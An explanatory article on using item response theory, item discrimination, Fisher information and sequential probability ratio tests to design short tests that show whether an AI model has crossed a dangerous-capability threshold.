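# Using item discrimination to choose test questions that show when an AI model nears a dangerous-capability threshold

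## What is item discrimination, and why look for it near a danger threshold?

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that relates a test taker's chance of answering a question correctly to the test taker's ability and a few properties of the question. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, developed it for human exams in the 1950s and 1960s, and large admissions tests such as the Graduate Record Examination use it today. One property of a question is its discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. On a question with high discrimination, a small increase in ability around a certain level takes test takers from nearly always failing to nearly always passing. One proposal in AI safety is to find such questions at the level where a model's abilities would become dangerous and use them to detect when a new model has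 reached it.

### Models as test takers

The theory carries over easily to AI. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. Each task is an item that the model passes or fails, such as a multiple-choice question about viruses or an instruction to break into a practice server.

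Most benchmark results are percentages. A percentage treats all items equally, as Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, and it doesn't show which items the model passed. Two models can each pass 60 of 100 hacking tasks but fail quite different ones. Some tasks may also be poor evidence of ability. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels, so a model could lose credit for a right answer. Item response theory instead uses the full table of passes and failures to estimate the items' properties and the models' abilities together.

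### The response curve

The version that matters here is the two-parameter model, or 2PL. It gives each model one number and each item two. A model's ability, θ (theta), is its position on a scale inferred from its answers. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing it, and its discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. The chance of passing is

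P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The graph of P against θ is the item's response curve, an S-shape that rises from near 0 to near 1. Its slope at any point is aP(1 − P). The curve is steepest at θ = b, where the chance P is one half and the slope is a/4.

Steepness is easier to picture as the range of ability over which the outcome is uncertain, taken here as a 10% to 90% chance of passing. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b), so the log-odds of passing rise linearly with ability. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, which a model reaches when its ability is ln 9 / a, or about 2.2/a, above the item's difficulty. A 10% chance lies the same distance below. The range is therefore about 4.4/a units wide, which is 4.4 units for an item with a = 1 and 1.5 units for an item with a = 3.

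Take two items of the same difficulty, b = 2, one fairly flat and one steep.

| Model's ability (θ) | Chance of passing the flat item (a = 1) | Chance of passing the steep item (a = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.8% |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model sits at 1.5 or at 2.5. A pass on the flat item is only 1.6 times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one, while a pass on the steep item is 4.5 times as likely. But models at 0 and at 1 both fail the steep item almost every time, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart, and the flat item works better there. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that as a grows without bound, the curve becomes a step, and the item separates only models that fall on opposite sides of one point.

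Discrimination also affects how answers add up to an ability estimate. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, observes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail items of different discrimination. This is because, in the formula, when models take the same items and the items' parameters are known, the most likely ability depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with a = 3 and two with a = 1. If one model passes only the items with a = 3 and another passes only those with a = 1, both score 50%, but their most likely abilities are about +0.45 and −0.45.

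Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually fix the scale by giving the tested models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average model in the set. Discrimination also depends on this scale. If analysts stretched the scale tenfold, every a would shrink tenfold and no predicted chance would change, because only the product a(θ − b) enters the formula. So "a = 3" describes an item relative to a particular group of models. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, stress that all these indicators may change when the set of systems or the set of problems changes.

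### Assumptions and rival models

The 2PL assumes that a single ability is enough to predict a model's chance of success on every item. A model that is very good at reverse engineering but very bad at attacking websites would break this assumption on a test that mixes the two. The assumption seems to hold better on narrower tests. Hofmann and colleagues got better results by fitting a separate one-ability model to each of six general benchmarks than by using one ability across all six or several abilities at once. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness together and concluded that summarising them took three factors rather than a single "safety ability".

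The other assumption is local independence. Among models of the same ability, passing one item should not make passing another more or less likely. Twenty hacking tasks that all depend on the same obscure trick would violate this, since a model that knows the trick passes all twenty. The estimation procedure multiplies the items' probabilities together as if the results were independent, so it would count one piece of knowledge twenty times and make the ability estimate seem far more certain than it is.

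The Rasch model, a simpler relative of the 2PL, gives every item the same discrimination and lets only difficulty vary. CAISI uses this form, citing its simplicity and strong predictive performance. However, it can't help anyone select steep items, because it treats all items as equally steep. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of passing an item. Under this model, DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass an item placed exactly midway between the two about 20% of the time and GPT-5.5 would pass it about 80% of the time, and no item could produce a wider gap.

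Real items seem to differ in steepness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Their items test whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully, so this is only indirect evidence about tests of hacking or virology, but items in those tests very likely differ in steepness too.

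The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor for guessing. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the chance of passing becomes c + (1 − c) times the 2PL curve, where c is the chance that even a very weak test taker passes. On a four-option question c might be near 25%, though in practice it often falls below the chance rate. Guessing flattens the curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the slope at the item's difficulty as a(1 − c)/4, so a floor of 25% reduces that slope by a quarter. They also consider the parameter inappropriate for tasks where a random agent would score poorly, such as video games. The same should apply to writing a working exploit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the extra parameter justified on at most one of their eight benchmarks, and they kept the 2PL.

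### The danger threshold and the proposal

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled but recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can evaluate capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. Capability thresholds are usually stated in words. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines its first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with potential for catastrophic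 damage. For hacking, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold is material help, beyond what other public tools offer, that would let a moderately skilled person find new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.

The proposal is to turn such a sentence into a cut point, θc, on the ability scale and build the test around it. Testers would give a large pool of relevant items to many existing models and estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. They would keep the items with high discrimination and difficulty close to θc, then give those items to each new model. A new model is probably above the threshold if it passes most of them and probably below if it fails most of them.

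One advantage of highly discriminating items is that a test needs fewer of them. Suppose ten items all have their difficulty at θc. With a = 3, a model half a unit below the cut point would pass 1.8 of them on average and a model half a unit above would pass 8.2, so a tester could usually tell the two apart. With a = 1, the averages would be 3.8 and 6.2, and the scores would often overlap. Using fewer items matters because realistic ones are expensive to run. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), use a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt by a model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

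Items near θc also have the highest Fisher information there, so their results narrow the estimate of ability most at the point where a developer must make a decision. A general benchmark spreads its items over the whole range of ability, and many of them help rank weak models that nobody is worried about. *From people to machines*, a blog post on psychometrics for AI, makes the related argument that testers who know the measurement properties of their items can quantify the uncertainty, and so judge whether an apparent crossing of the threshold is noise.

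### Where the idea comes from, and who has tried it

Hofmann and colleagues credit the two-parameter model to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, in 1952, and to Allan Birnbaum, in 1968. Designers of tests for people have long selected items by how much information they provide. In computerised adaptive testing, the computer picks each next question to be most informative at the test taker's current estimated ability, which changes during the test. The safety proposal is to pick questions that are most informative at a fixed ability level, the cut point.

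Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues were applying item response theory to machine learning by 2016, and John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used it on language processing datasets in 2019. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo then used it to analyse agents that play Atari and other video games. More recently, researchers have used it to test models with fewer items. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated items on 102 language models, then chose items adaptively to test other models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, their estimates were more valid and less noisy than those from random selection, with fifty times fewer items.

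As of early December 2026, no developer or government institute appears to have published a dangerous-capability test with items chosen for how well they discriminate at a threshold. Several have come close. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a separate ability scale for hacking, which is the right kind of scale, but CAISI assumed that all items discriminate equally and marked no danger point on the scale. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also uses an approach inspired by item response theory to compare the model with its rivals.

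Anthropic makes threshold decisions, and its biological tests use cut-offs on raw scores. The cut-off is 0.80 on two long virology tasks and 0.221, the experts' average, on a multimodal virology exam. Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded all three cut-offs, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and 0.58 on the exam, but Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. For its threshold on automating AI research, one of Anthropic's inputs is a general capability index that it fits with item response theory. The index combines many benchmarks, whereas the proposal calls for items picked near the threshold.

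Two methods from cybersecurity use item difficulty but not item discrimination. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, plots a model's success rate against difficulty level and finds where the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) fits a curve for each model of success against the time a human expert would need, so steepness is estimated for each model rather than each item.

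Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the most similar method. They fitted the 2PL to 192 models, selected items by Fisher information and recovered each of their three factors with a fixed test of 25 items. But their benchmarks measure how models respond to harmful requests, not whether they are able to fulfil them, and they chose the items in their fixed tests to be informative across the whole range of models rather than near a danger threshold.

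## Which items say most about the side of the threshold a model is on?

To choose items for a decision at the cut point, a tester needs to know how much each item would contribute there. The usual measure is the item's Fisher information at that point.

### Deriving the information in an item

Suppose a model of ability θ passes an item with probability P. The item's Fisher information is the average squared slope, with respect to θ, of the log probability of the result (pass or fail). A steep slope means the result would have been noticeably more or less likely at a slightly different ability, so the result helps to estimate θ.

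Under the 2PL the response curve has slope aP(1 − P). If the model passes, the log-probability is ln P, with slope aP(1 − P)/P = a(1 − P). If it fails, the log-probability is ln(1 − P), with slope −aP. Weighting each squared slope by the chance of that result gives

I(θ) = P · a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) · a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens at θ = b, so an item's information peaks at its difficulty, where it equals a²/4. Because peak information grows with the square of the discrimination a, an item with a = 3 has nine times the peak information of an item with a = 1.

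Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, derived the same quantity differently. He defined the information in a test score as the square of the rate at which the expected score rises with ability, divided by the variance of the score. For a single item, the rate is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which gives the formula above. Information is therefore high where a small gain in ability changes the expected score a lot relative to the score's random variation.

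If local independence holds, the information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. Ten items with a = 3 and difficulty at the cut point have total information of 22.5 there, for a standard error of about 0.21. Ten items with a = 1 and the same difficulty have 2.5, for a standard error of about 0.63. The approximation is rough for a test this short, but it still gives a fair idea of how much higher discrimination helps.

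### A steep item in the wrong place

High discrimination only helps if the item's difficulty is close enough to the cut point. Suppose the cut point is at θc = 1.5. A steep item with a = 3 and b = 1.5 has information of 2.25 there, and a flat item with a = 1 and b = 1.5 has 0.25. If both items instead have b = 0, the steep item's information falls to 0.10 and the flat item's to 0.15, so the flat item is the better choice. A model at the cut point passes this easier steep item 99% of the time, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass. The same model passes the flat item 82% of the time, so the result is less predictable and the tester can learn more from it.

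The table gives the information at the cut point for items of four discriminations.

| Distance from item's difficulty to cut point | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A tester who picked the items with the highest discrimination from a pool would always choose those with a = 5, but these are the worst items in the table at a distance of 1 or more.

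Veerkamp and Berger (1999), in *Optimal Item Discrimination and Maximum Information for Logistic IRT Models*, worked out which discrimination is best for an item at a given distance from the ability of interest. Without guessing, the derivation is short. Let d be the distance between the item's difficulty and the cut point, and write x = ad. For an item that is too easy by d, the chance of passing at the cut point is P = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the information is x²P(1 − P)/d². Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

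2/x = 2P − 1

The solution is x ≈ 2.4, so the best discrimination for an item at distance d from the cut point is a ≈ 2.4/d, whether the item is too easy or too hard. That is about 4.8 at a distance of 0.5, 2.4 at 1, and 1.6 at 1.5. Raising the discrimination above 2.4/d makes the item less informative at the cut point. At the best discrimination, a model at the cut point passes the item about 92% of the time if the item is too easy and 8% if it is too hard.

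Extra steepness helps only while an item's difficulty is within 2.4/a of the cut point. That margin is 0.8 units on each side for an item with a = 3, and just under 0.5 for one with a = 5. Testers who use steeper items therefore need to know the items' difficulties and the cut point more accurately.

### How much the best items change with ability

On real benchmarks, the items selected vary considerably with the ability level they are chosen for. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model whose ability rose steadily from −7 to +7 during training and calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test. The most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end.

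That simulation covers a very wide range of abilities. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, made a more demanding comparison, over a range of two units. They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems translated into several languages. For each of 11 languages, they fitted the 2PL and selected the most informative half of the items at each of the abilities −1, 0 and +1. They compared selections using Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves would have a similarity of about 0.33.

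| Abilities compared | Mean Jaccard similarity | Items in common, out of 125 (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and 0 | 0.64 | 97 |
| 0 and +1 | 0.43 | 75 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.23 | 47 |
| Two random halves | 0.33 | 62 |

The selections for −1 and +1 had fewer items in common than random selections would. An item that is very informative at one of these abilities is therefore less likely than average to be in the more informative half at the other. The items are school problems and none of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to tests of hacking or virology. But a danger threshold will probably be well above the average ability of the calibration models, in which case a short test built to be informative at that average would be a poor starting point.

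In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, the subject with the steepest questions was not the one with the largest share of its information at high abilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted the 2PL to 29 models' answers to 428 of the benchmark's questions. Computer science questions had the highest median discrimination of any subject, 2.63, and engineering questions had the lowest, 0.77. But engineering had 69% of its information at abilities above 0, the largest share of any subject, and only the two or three strongest models were in that range. Engineering questions were also much harder, with a median difficulty of 1.65 against 0.10 for computer science. There were only 18 of them, however, and the 69% is a share of the subject's own information, so the individual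 questions weren't necessarily the best available for strong models. Information in the whole set peaked at −0.35 and dropped sharply above 0, although the exact position of the peak shifted when the fit was restarted from different values.

### When the difficulty or the cut point is uncertain

If a tester knows the cut point and the item difficulties exactly, every item's difficulty should equal the cut point. *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952) found that equally steep items separate people near a single ability level better when they all have the right difficulty for that level than when their difficulties vary. In practice, the cut point and the difficulties are both estimates, and errors in the cut point have different effects from errors in the difficulties.

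Errors in the items' estimated difficulties partly cancel if they are independent. If a tester estimates the cut point at 1.5 and picks ten items with that estimated difficulty, their true difficulties will be scattered around 1.5, and some will be close to it. An error in the cut point doesn't cancel in this way, because it shifts the cut point by the same amount relative to every item. If the true cut point is 2.5, all ten items would be a full unit too easy even if their difficulty estimates were exact.

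An item's information equals its discrimination, a, times the slope of its response curve. Because the response curve rises from 0 to 1, the total area under the information curve is exactly a. A steeper item has more information in total but concentrates it in a narrower range of ability. Averaged over a range of possible cut points much wider than the curve, an item's information is therefore proportional to a rather than a². Steeper items are still better on average, but they are riskier, because a very steep item is excellent if the cut point falls near the peak of its information curve and nearly useless otherwise.

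Spreading the difficulties over a band reduces the risk of placing them all at one point. The next table compares ten items at 1.5 with ten spaced evenly from 0.6 to 2.4. It shows the total information each set provides at the true cut point, for different distances between that point and 1.5.

| True cut point's distance from 1.5 | a = 3, all at 1.5 | a = 3, spread | a = 5, all at 1.5 | a = 5, spread |
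| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 62.5 | 24.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 12.1 | 17.5 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 12.5 |

With a = 5, the spread test is already better when the error is half a unit, and it has more than seven times the information when the error is a full unit. The case for spreading is weaker with a = 3, because each item covers a fairly wide range. A reasonable rule is to make the band about as wide as the uncertainty about θc.

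In *Some New Item Selection Criteria for Adaptive Testing*, Veerkamp and Berger (1997) generalized this idea by replacing information at one ability with an average over many, weighted toward the more plausible ones. Their weights reflect uncertainty about the test taker's ability, but a tester can weight possible cut points in the same way. In simulated human tests, Barrada, Olea and colleagues found that such averages gave more precise estimates early on, when little is known about ability.

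Fisher information at a single point can also mislead testers when they are certain of the cut. Testers usually accept either decision for models within an indifference zone, from θc − δ to θc + δ, so items need to separate a model at the bottom of the zone from one at the top. Eggen (1998), in *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proposed choosing items by Kullback-Leibler information, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the result at the two edges. He calculated the average for a test taker at the upper edge.

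In a zone from 1 to 2 with the cut at 1.5, an item with a = 10 and b = 1.9 has a Fisher information of 1.8 at the cut, less than the 2.25 of an item with a = 3 and b = 1.5. But a model at the bottom of the zone would pass the first item about once in 8,000 attempts, and a model at the top would pass it 73% of the time, so one pass would be almost conclusive evidence that a model is at the top rather than the bottom. The first item's Kullback-Leibler information is 6.0, against 0.95 for the second. Fisher information doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how well an item detects tiny changes in ability around 1.5.

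Discrimination also has less weight in Eggen's measure, as he points out. For an item at the centre of the same zone, raising a from 3 to 10 multiplies the Fisher information by 11 and the Kullback-Leibler information by about 5. In his simulations, which used a bank of adult mathematics items, his rule sometimes did better than selection by Fisher information and never did worse. The two measures will mostly give similar results for items of ordinary steepness, so the choice between them matters mainly when a pool contains very steep items.

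### Guessing

Lucky guesses also lower an item's information. In the three-parameter model, with its guessing floor c, the information becomes

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

For the earlier item with a = 3 and difficulty at the cut point, setting c = 0.25 lowers the information there from 2.25 to 1.35, a loss of 40%. The tester would need about five such items to get as much information as three items without guessing.

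Guessing removes much more information from items that are too hard than from items that are too easy. With a = 3 and a difficulty one unit above the cut point, guessing reduces the information from 0.41 to 0.05, because most passes at the cut point are then guesses. With a difficulty one unit below the cut point, guessing reduces the information only to 0.30. A tester who is unsure of the cut point should therefore choose multiple-choice items that are slightly too easy rather than slightly too hard.

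### What discrimination adds to difficulty

Testers could avoid estimating discrimination by using the Rasch model and choosing the items whose difficulty is closest to the cut point. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) appears to support this approach. It analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with each run made by an AI model inside a scaffold. It fitted both the Rasch model and the 2PL, which lets discrimination vary between items, to the 473 problems that some but not all runs had solved. The 2PL fitted clearly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its Akaike information criterion was 50,663, against 53,181 for Rasch (lower is better), and the stricter Bayesian criterion also favoured it. The median discrimination was 2.3. However, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at .995, so the paper concluded that the Rasch model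 ranks runs almost as well.

The two findings are compatible. Every run took the same 473 problems. The Rasch estimate depends on how many of them the run solved, and the 2PL estimate depends on the total discrimination of the problems it solved. With this many problems, a run that solves more also tends to have a higher total discrimination, so the two totals rise almost together. The runs also differed widely, solving between 0.4% and 79% of the full benchmark, and large differences make a high correlation easier to reach. Even with a correlation of .995, the two estimates typically differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so they could place a run very close to a cut point on opposite sides of it.

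Discrimination matters more when the test has ten items rather than 473. If every item in a pool has its difficulty at the cut point, but half have a = 1 and half have a = 3, they all look equally good under the Rasch model. Ten items drawn at random would have total information of 12.5 on average, while ten chosen for high discrimination would have 22.5. A tester who chose items by difficulty alone would need 18 to do as well. If each item is a simulated attack lasting hours, the eight extra items would add considerably to the testing time.

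Discrimination also greatly changes which items a tester picks. Dhar and colleagues compared the half of the MGSM items that was most informative under Rasch with the half that was most informative under the 2PL. At an ability of 0, the two halves had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.40, which means they shared about 71 of their 125 items, compared with about 62 expected by chance.

Whether the 2PL's picks are better depends on the purpose. Dhar and colleagues also checked how well half of the items reproduced the ranking of models on a full benchmark. They used Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam, and tested the selections on models left out of the fitting. Items chosen by their 2PL difficulty alone gave a median rank correlation of .93. Adding discrimination to the selection lowered it to .83, while random items gave about .70. On MGSM, adding discrimination lowered the correlation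 only from .97 to .95.

The researchers link the drop to their finding that an item's discrimination varies between languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because these selections and rankings were in the same language. Errors in the estimated discriminations may have contributed. Another likely cause is that the selection favoured steep items near an ability of 0 but was judged on how it ranked all models, including those far from 0. To compare selections for a threshold test, we would count how many models each one places on the correct side of the cut, which a ranking doesn't measure.

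Choosing items by difficulty alone works well. Bulut ran an adaptive test that ignored discrimination and always picked the problem whose difficulty was closest to the current ability estimate. Estimates from ten problems correlated .94 with those from the full benchmark, compared with .88 for ten random problems. With 25 problems, the correlation reached .98. It therefore makes sense to find items with difficulties near the cut point first, then use discrimination to choose among them. The reliability of that second step depends on how well testers can estimate discrimination from existing models.

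### The attenuation paradox

Psychometricians noticed long ago that steeper items can make a test worse, an effect Jane Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954. Steeper items make a test more reliable, meaning that its scores are more consistent. Up to a point, they also make it more valid, which here means that the scores follow true ability more closely. Beyond that point, steeper items make the test less valid.

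To see why, consider the extreme case in which ten items have the same difficulty and are so steep that luck plays no part. Anyone who passes one item passes them all, so the only possible scores are 0 and 10. The test is perfectly reliable, but it measures no more than one item would, because everyone on the same side of that difficulty gets the same score. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces this argument to Ledyard Tucker, who made it eight years before Loevinger named it.

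The reversal can begin at ordinary levels of steepness. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, calculated that when ability is normally distributed, scores on a test of 100 identical items follow true ability most closely if the items correlate with each other at less than 0.3. If half of the test takers pass each item, that corresponds to a discrimination below about 1.6. The median problem on SWE-bench Verified is steeper than that. Steepness causes this problem when the items are equally difficult. Birnbaum observed that infinitely steep items would order people without error, and with enough different difficulties such items would give a fine-grained scale.

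A threshold test is unusual because the tester only needs to know which side of the line a model is on. A split into zeros and perfect scores would therefore be ideal, provided the line is in the right place. Engelhard quotes Harold Gulliksen, who in 1945 considered a test that gives half the population zero and the other half full marks undesirable "for obvious reasons". Lord (1954), replying to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, also supported judging a test by the decision it serves. He argued that a single validity figure for a whole group averages together very different situations, and that the basic concept should be a test's power to discriminate for a specified decision about a specified person. He also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the attenuation paradox arises in real achievement tests.

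A test that measures nothing away from the cut point is therefore acceptable if the decision is a single yes or no, the tester is fairly confident of the cut, and nobody will use the score for anything else. The last condition is hard to meet because developers also want to know how close a model is to the threshold, so that they can prepare safeguards in time. Suppose a developer's models gain one unit of ability per generation and take ten items with discrimination a = 3 and difficulty b = 1.5. Models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would on average pass 0.1, 1.8, 8.2 and 9.9 of the items. The first score would look much like that of a far weaker model, and only the second would give any warning before the models crossed the threshold. Adding a few easier items, or running a broader benchmark alongside, would give more notice.

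Some developers have several thresholds in the same area, each with stronger safeguards than the last. The tester can then put a cluster of steep items at each threshold and leave gaps between the clusters. *The Sample Strategy of a Test Information Function in Computerized Test Design* (1991), a report from the Dutch testing institute Cito, found that the dips in information these gaps create may be an advantage when sorting people into up to about ten adjacent classes. A model whose ability falls in a gap gets an imprecise ability estimate, but its class is still clear.

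## How many items does a decision need, and how often will it be wrong?

A model close to the cut point will pass some well-chosen items and fail others, so the tester needs a rule for when the results are one-sided enough to decide. Pass-or-fail exams for people have the same problem, and many computerised ones use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It was first used in quality control, to judge whether enough of a factory's products met their specifications, according to *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008). In an exam, the tester gives items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so clear cases take few items and close ones take many.

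### How the SPRT works

The SPRT compares the hypothesis that the model's ability is at the bottom edge of the indifference zone, θc − δ, with the hypothesis that it is at the top edge, θc + δ. The test needs an indifference zone because no finite test can reliably classify a model whose ability is almost exactly at the cut point.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose δ and two tolerated error rates: m, the chance of a missed crossing for a model at the top edge of the zone, and f, the chance of a false alarm for a model at the bottom edge.
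2. Calculate two limits. The limit for flagging a model is ln((1 − m)/f), and the limit for clearing it is ln(m/(1 − f)), which is negative.
3. Start a running total at zero, and give the model the unused item with the most Fisher information at the cut point.
4. Let P₂ and P₁ be the chances of passing that item at the top and bottom edges. If the model passes, add ln(P₂/P₁) to the total. If it fails, add ln((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)), which is negative.
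5. Declare the model above the threshold if the total has reached the flagging limit, and below it if the total has reached the clearing limit. Otherwise give another item.

The running total is the log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the higher ability explains the model's answers than the lower one does.

For an item whose difficulty equals the cut point, the 2PL gives P₂ = 1/(1 + exp(−aδ)) and P₁ = 1 − P₂. A pass then adds aδ to the total and a failure subtracts aδ. If all the items are equally steep, the tester only has to subtract the number of failures from the number of passes.

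With δ = 0.5 and tolerated errors of 5% each way, the limits are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. If a = 3, each answer moves the total by 1.5, so the tester flags a model after two net passes and clears it after two net failures. A model that passes, fails, passes and passes again has totals of 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3.0, so the tester flags it after the fourth item. If a = 1, each answer moves the total by 0.5, so the tester needs six net passes or failures to decide.

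The difference in average length is even larger, because flat items also produce more contradictory answers. A model at the top edge passes 82% of the steep items, for a gain of 0.64 net passes per item, so the decision takes 2.9 items on average. The same model passes 62% of the flat items, for a gain of 0.24, so the decision takes 22. It is wrong 4.7% of the time in both cases. A fixed-length test would need five steep items or about 45 flat ones for similar accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this sequential one when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

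*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives a general rule for quickly estimating the length of a sequential test. The number of observations needed is about ln(1/f) divided by the Kullback-Leibler information in each one. For items at the cut point, that information is aδ(2P₂ − 1), which is 0.95 for the steep items and 0.12 for the flat ones. The estimates are therefore about 3 steep items or 24 flat ones, close to the exact averages.

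When aδ is small, the information is roughly (aδ)²/2, so halving the width of the zone makes the test about four times as long. With δ = 0.25, the average rises from 22 items to 87 for a = 1 and from 2.9 to 10 for a = 3. Eggen simulated this trade-off with a bank of 250 adult mathematics items and a maximum of 25 items per person. Narrowing the zone from 0.4 to 0.2 standard deviations on each side of the cut raised the average length from 11 items to 23, but raised the share of correct decisions only from 95.2% to 95.8%. Suen (2022), in *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules*, repeats advice to try several widths in simulation and keep the one that gives the shortest test with acceptable accuracy.

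These lengths assume that the items are as steep as the tester believes, which matters most for very steep items. With a = 6 and δ = 0.5, one answer moves the total by 3.0, past the limit, so the tester would decide from a single item. Most testers would also want a minimum length. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) required at least 30 items in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, partly to avoid stopping on lucky guesses.

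Passes and failures carry unequal weight on items away from the cut point. If an item with a = 3 is one unit too easy, a pass adds only 0.19 and a failure subtracts 2.81, so one failure nearly clears the model. A tester should be wary of that failure if it might have had a cause unrelated to ability. If the item is one unit too hard, the values are reversed, and one pass nearly flags the model.

Testers can't get the same savings by watching an ordinary benchmark score and stopping when it looks conclusive, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and calls for sequential testing in AI evaluation. Its method checks results after preset batches and requires stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. One of its proposed stopping rules ends an evaluation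 once a model's score is confidently above or below a threshold. The SPRT's limits already allow for repeated checks. If testers flag a model only when the total reaches ln(1/f), the chance of ever flagging a model at the bottom edge is at most f, however often they check. Testers can therefore run long tasks in batches, though they will sometimes run a few more tasks than they needed.

### When a missed crossing costs more than a false alarm

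In a safety test, a missed crossing is usually worse than a false alarm, so the two error rates usually shouldn't be equal. After a missed crossing, a developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delay while testers look more closely, but the developer can reverse both. A tester might tolerate 1% missed crossings and 10% false alarms.

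The flagging limit is then ln 9.9, or 2.29, and the clearing limit is −ln 90, or −4.50. With a = 3 and δ = 0.5, a tester flags a model after two net passes and clears it after three net failures. The stricter demand on missed crossings mostly affects the clearing limit, because a missed crossing happens when the tester clears a model too soon.

| Tolerated missed crossings / false alarms | a | Net passes to flag | Net failures to clear | Average items, model at bottom edge | Average items, model at cut point | Average items, model at top edge |
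| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 1 | 6 | 6 | 22 | 36 | 22 |
| 5% / 5% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 1% / 10% | 1 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 45 | 20 |
| 1% / 10% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | 6 | 3.1 |

Wald's limits are approximate, and the total moves in whole steps. The actual error rates for the last row are 1.1% missed crossings and 4.9% false alarms.

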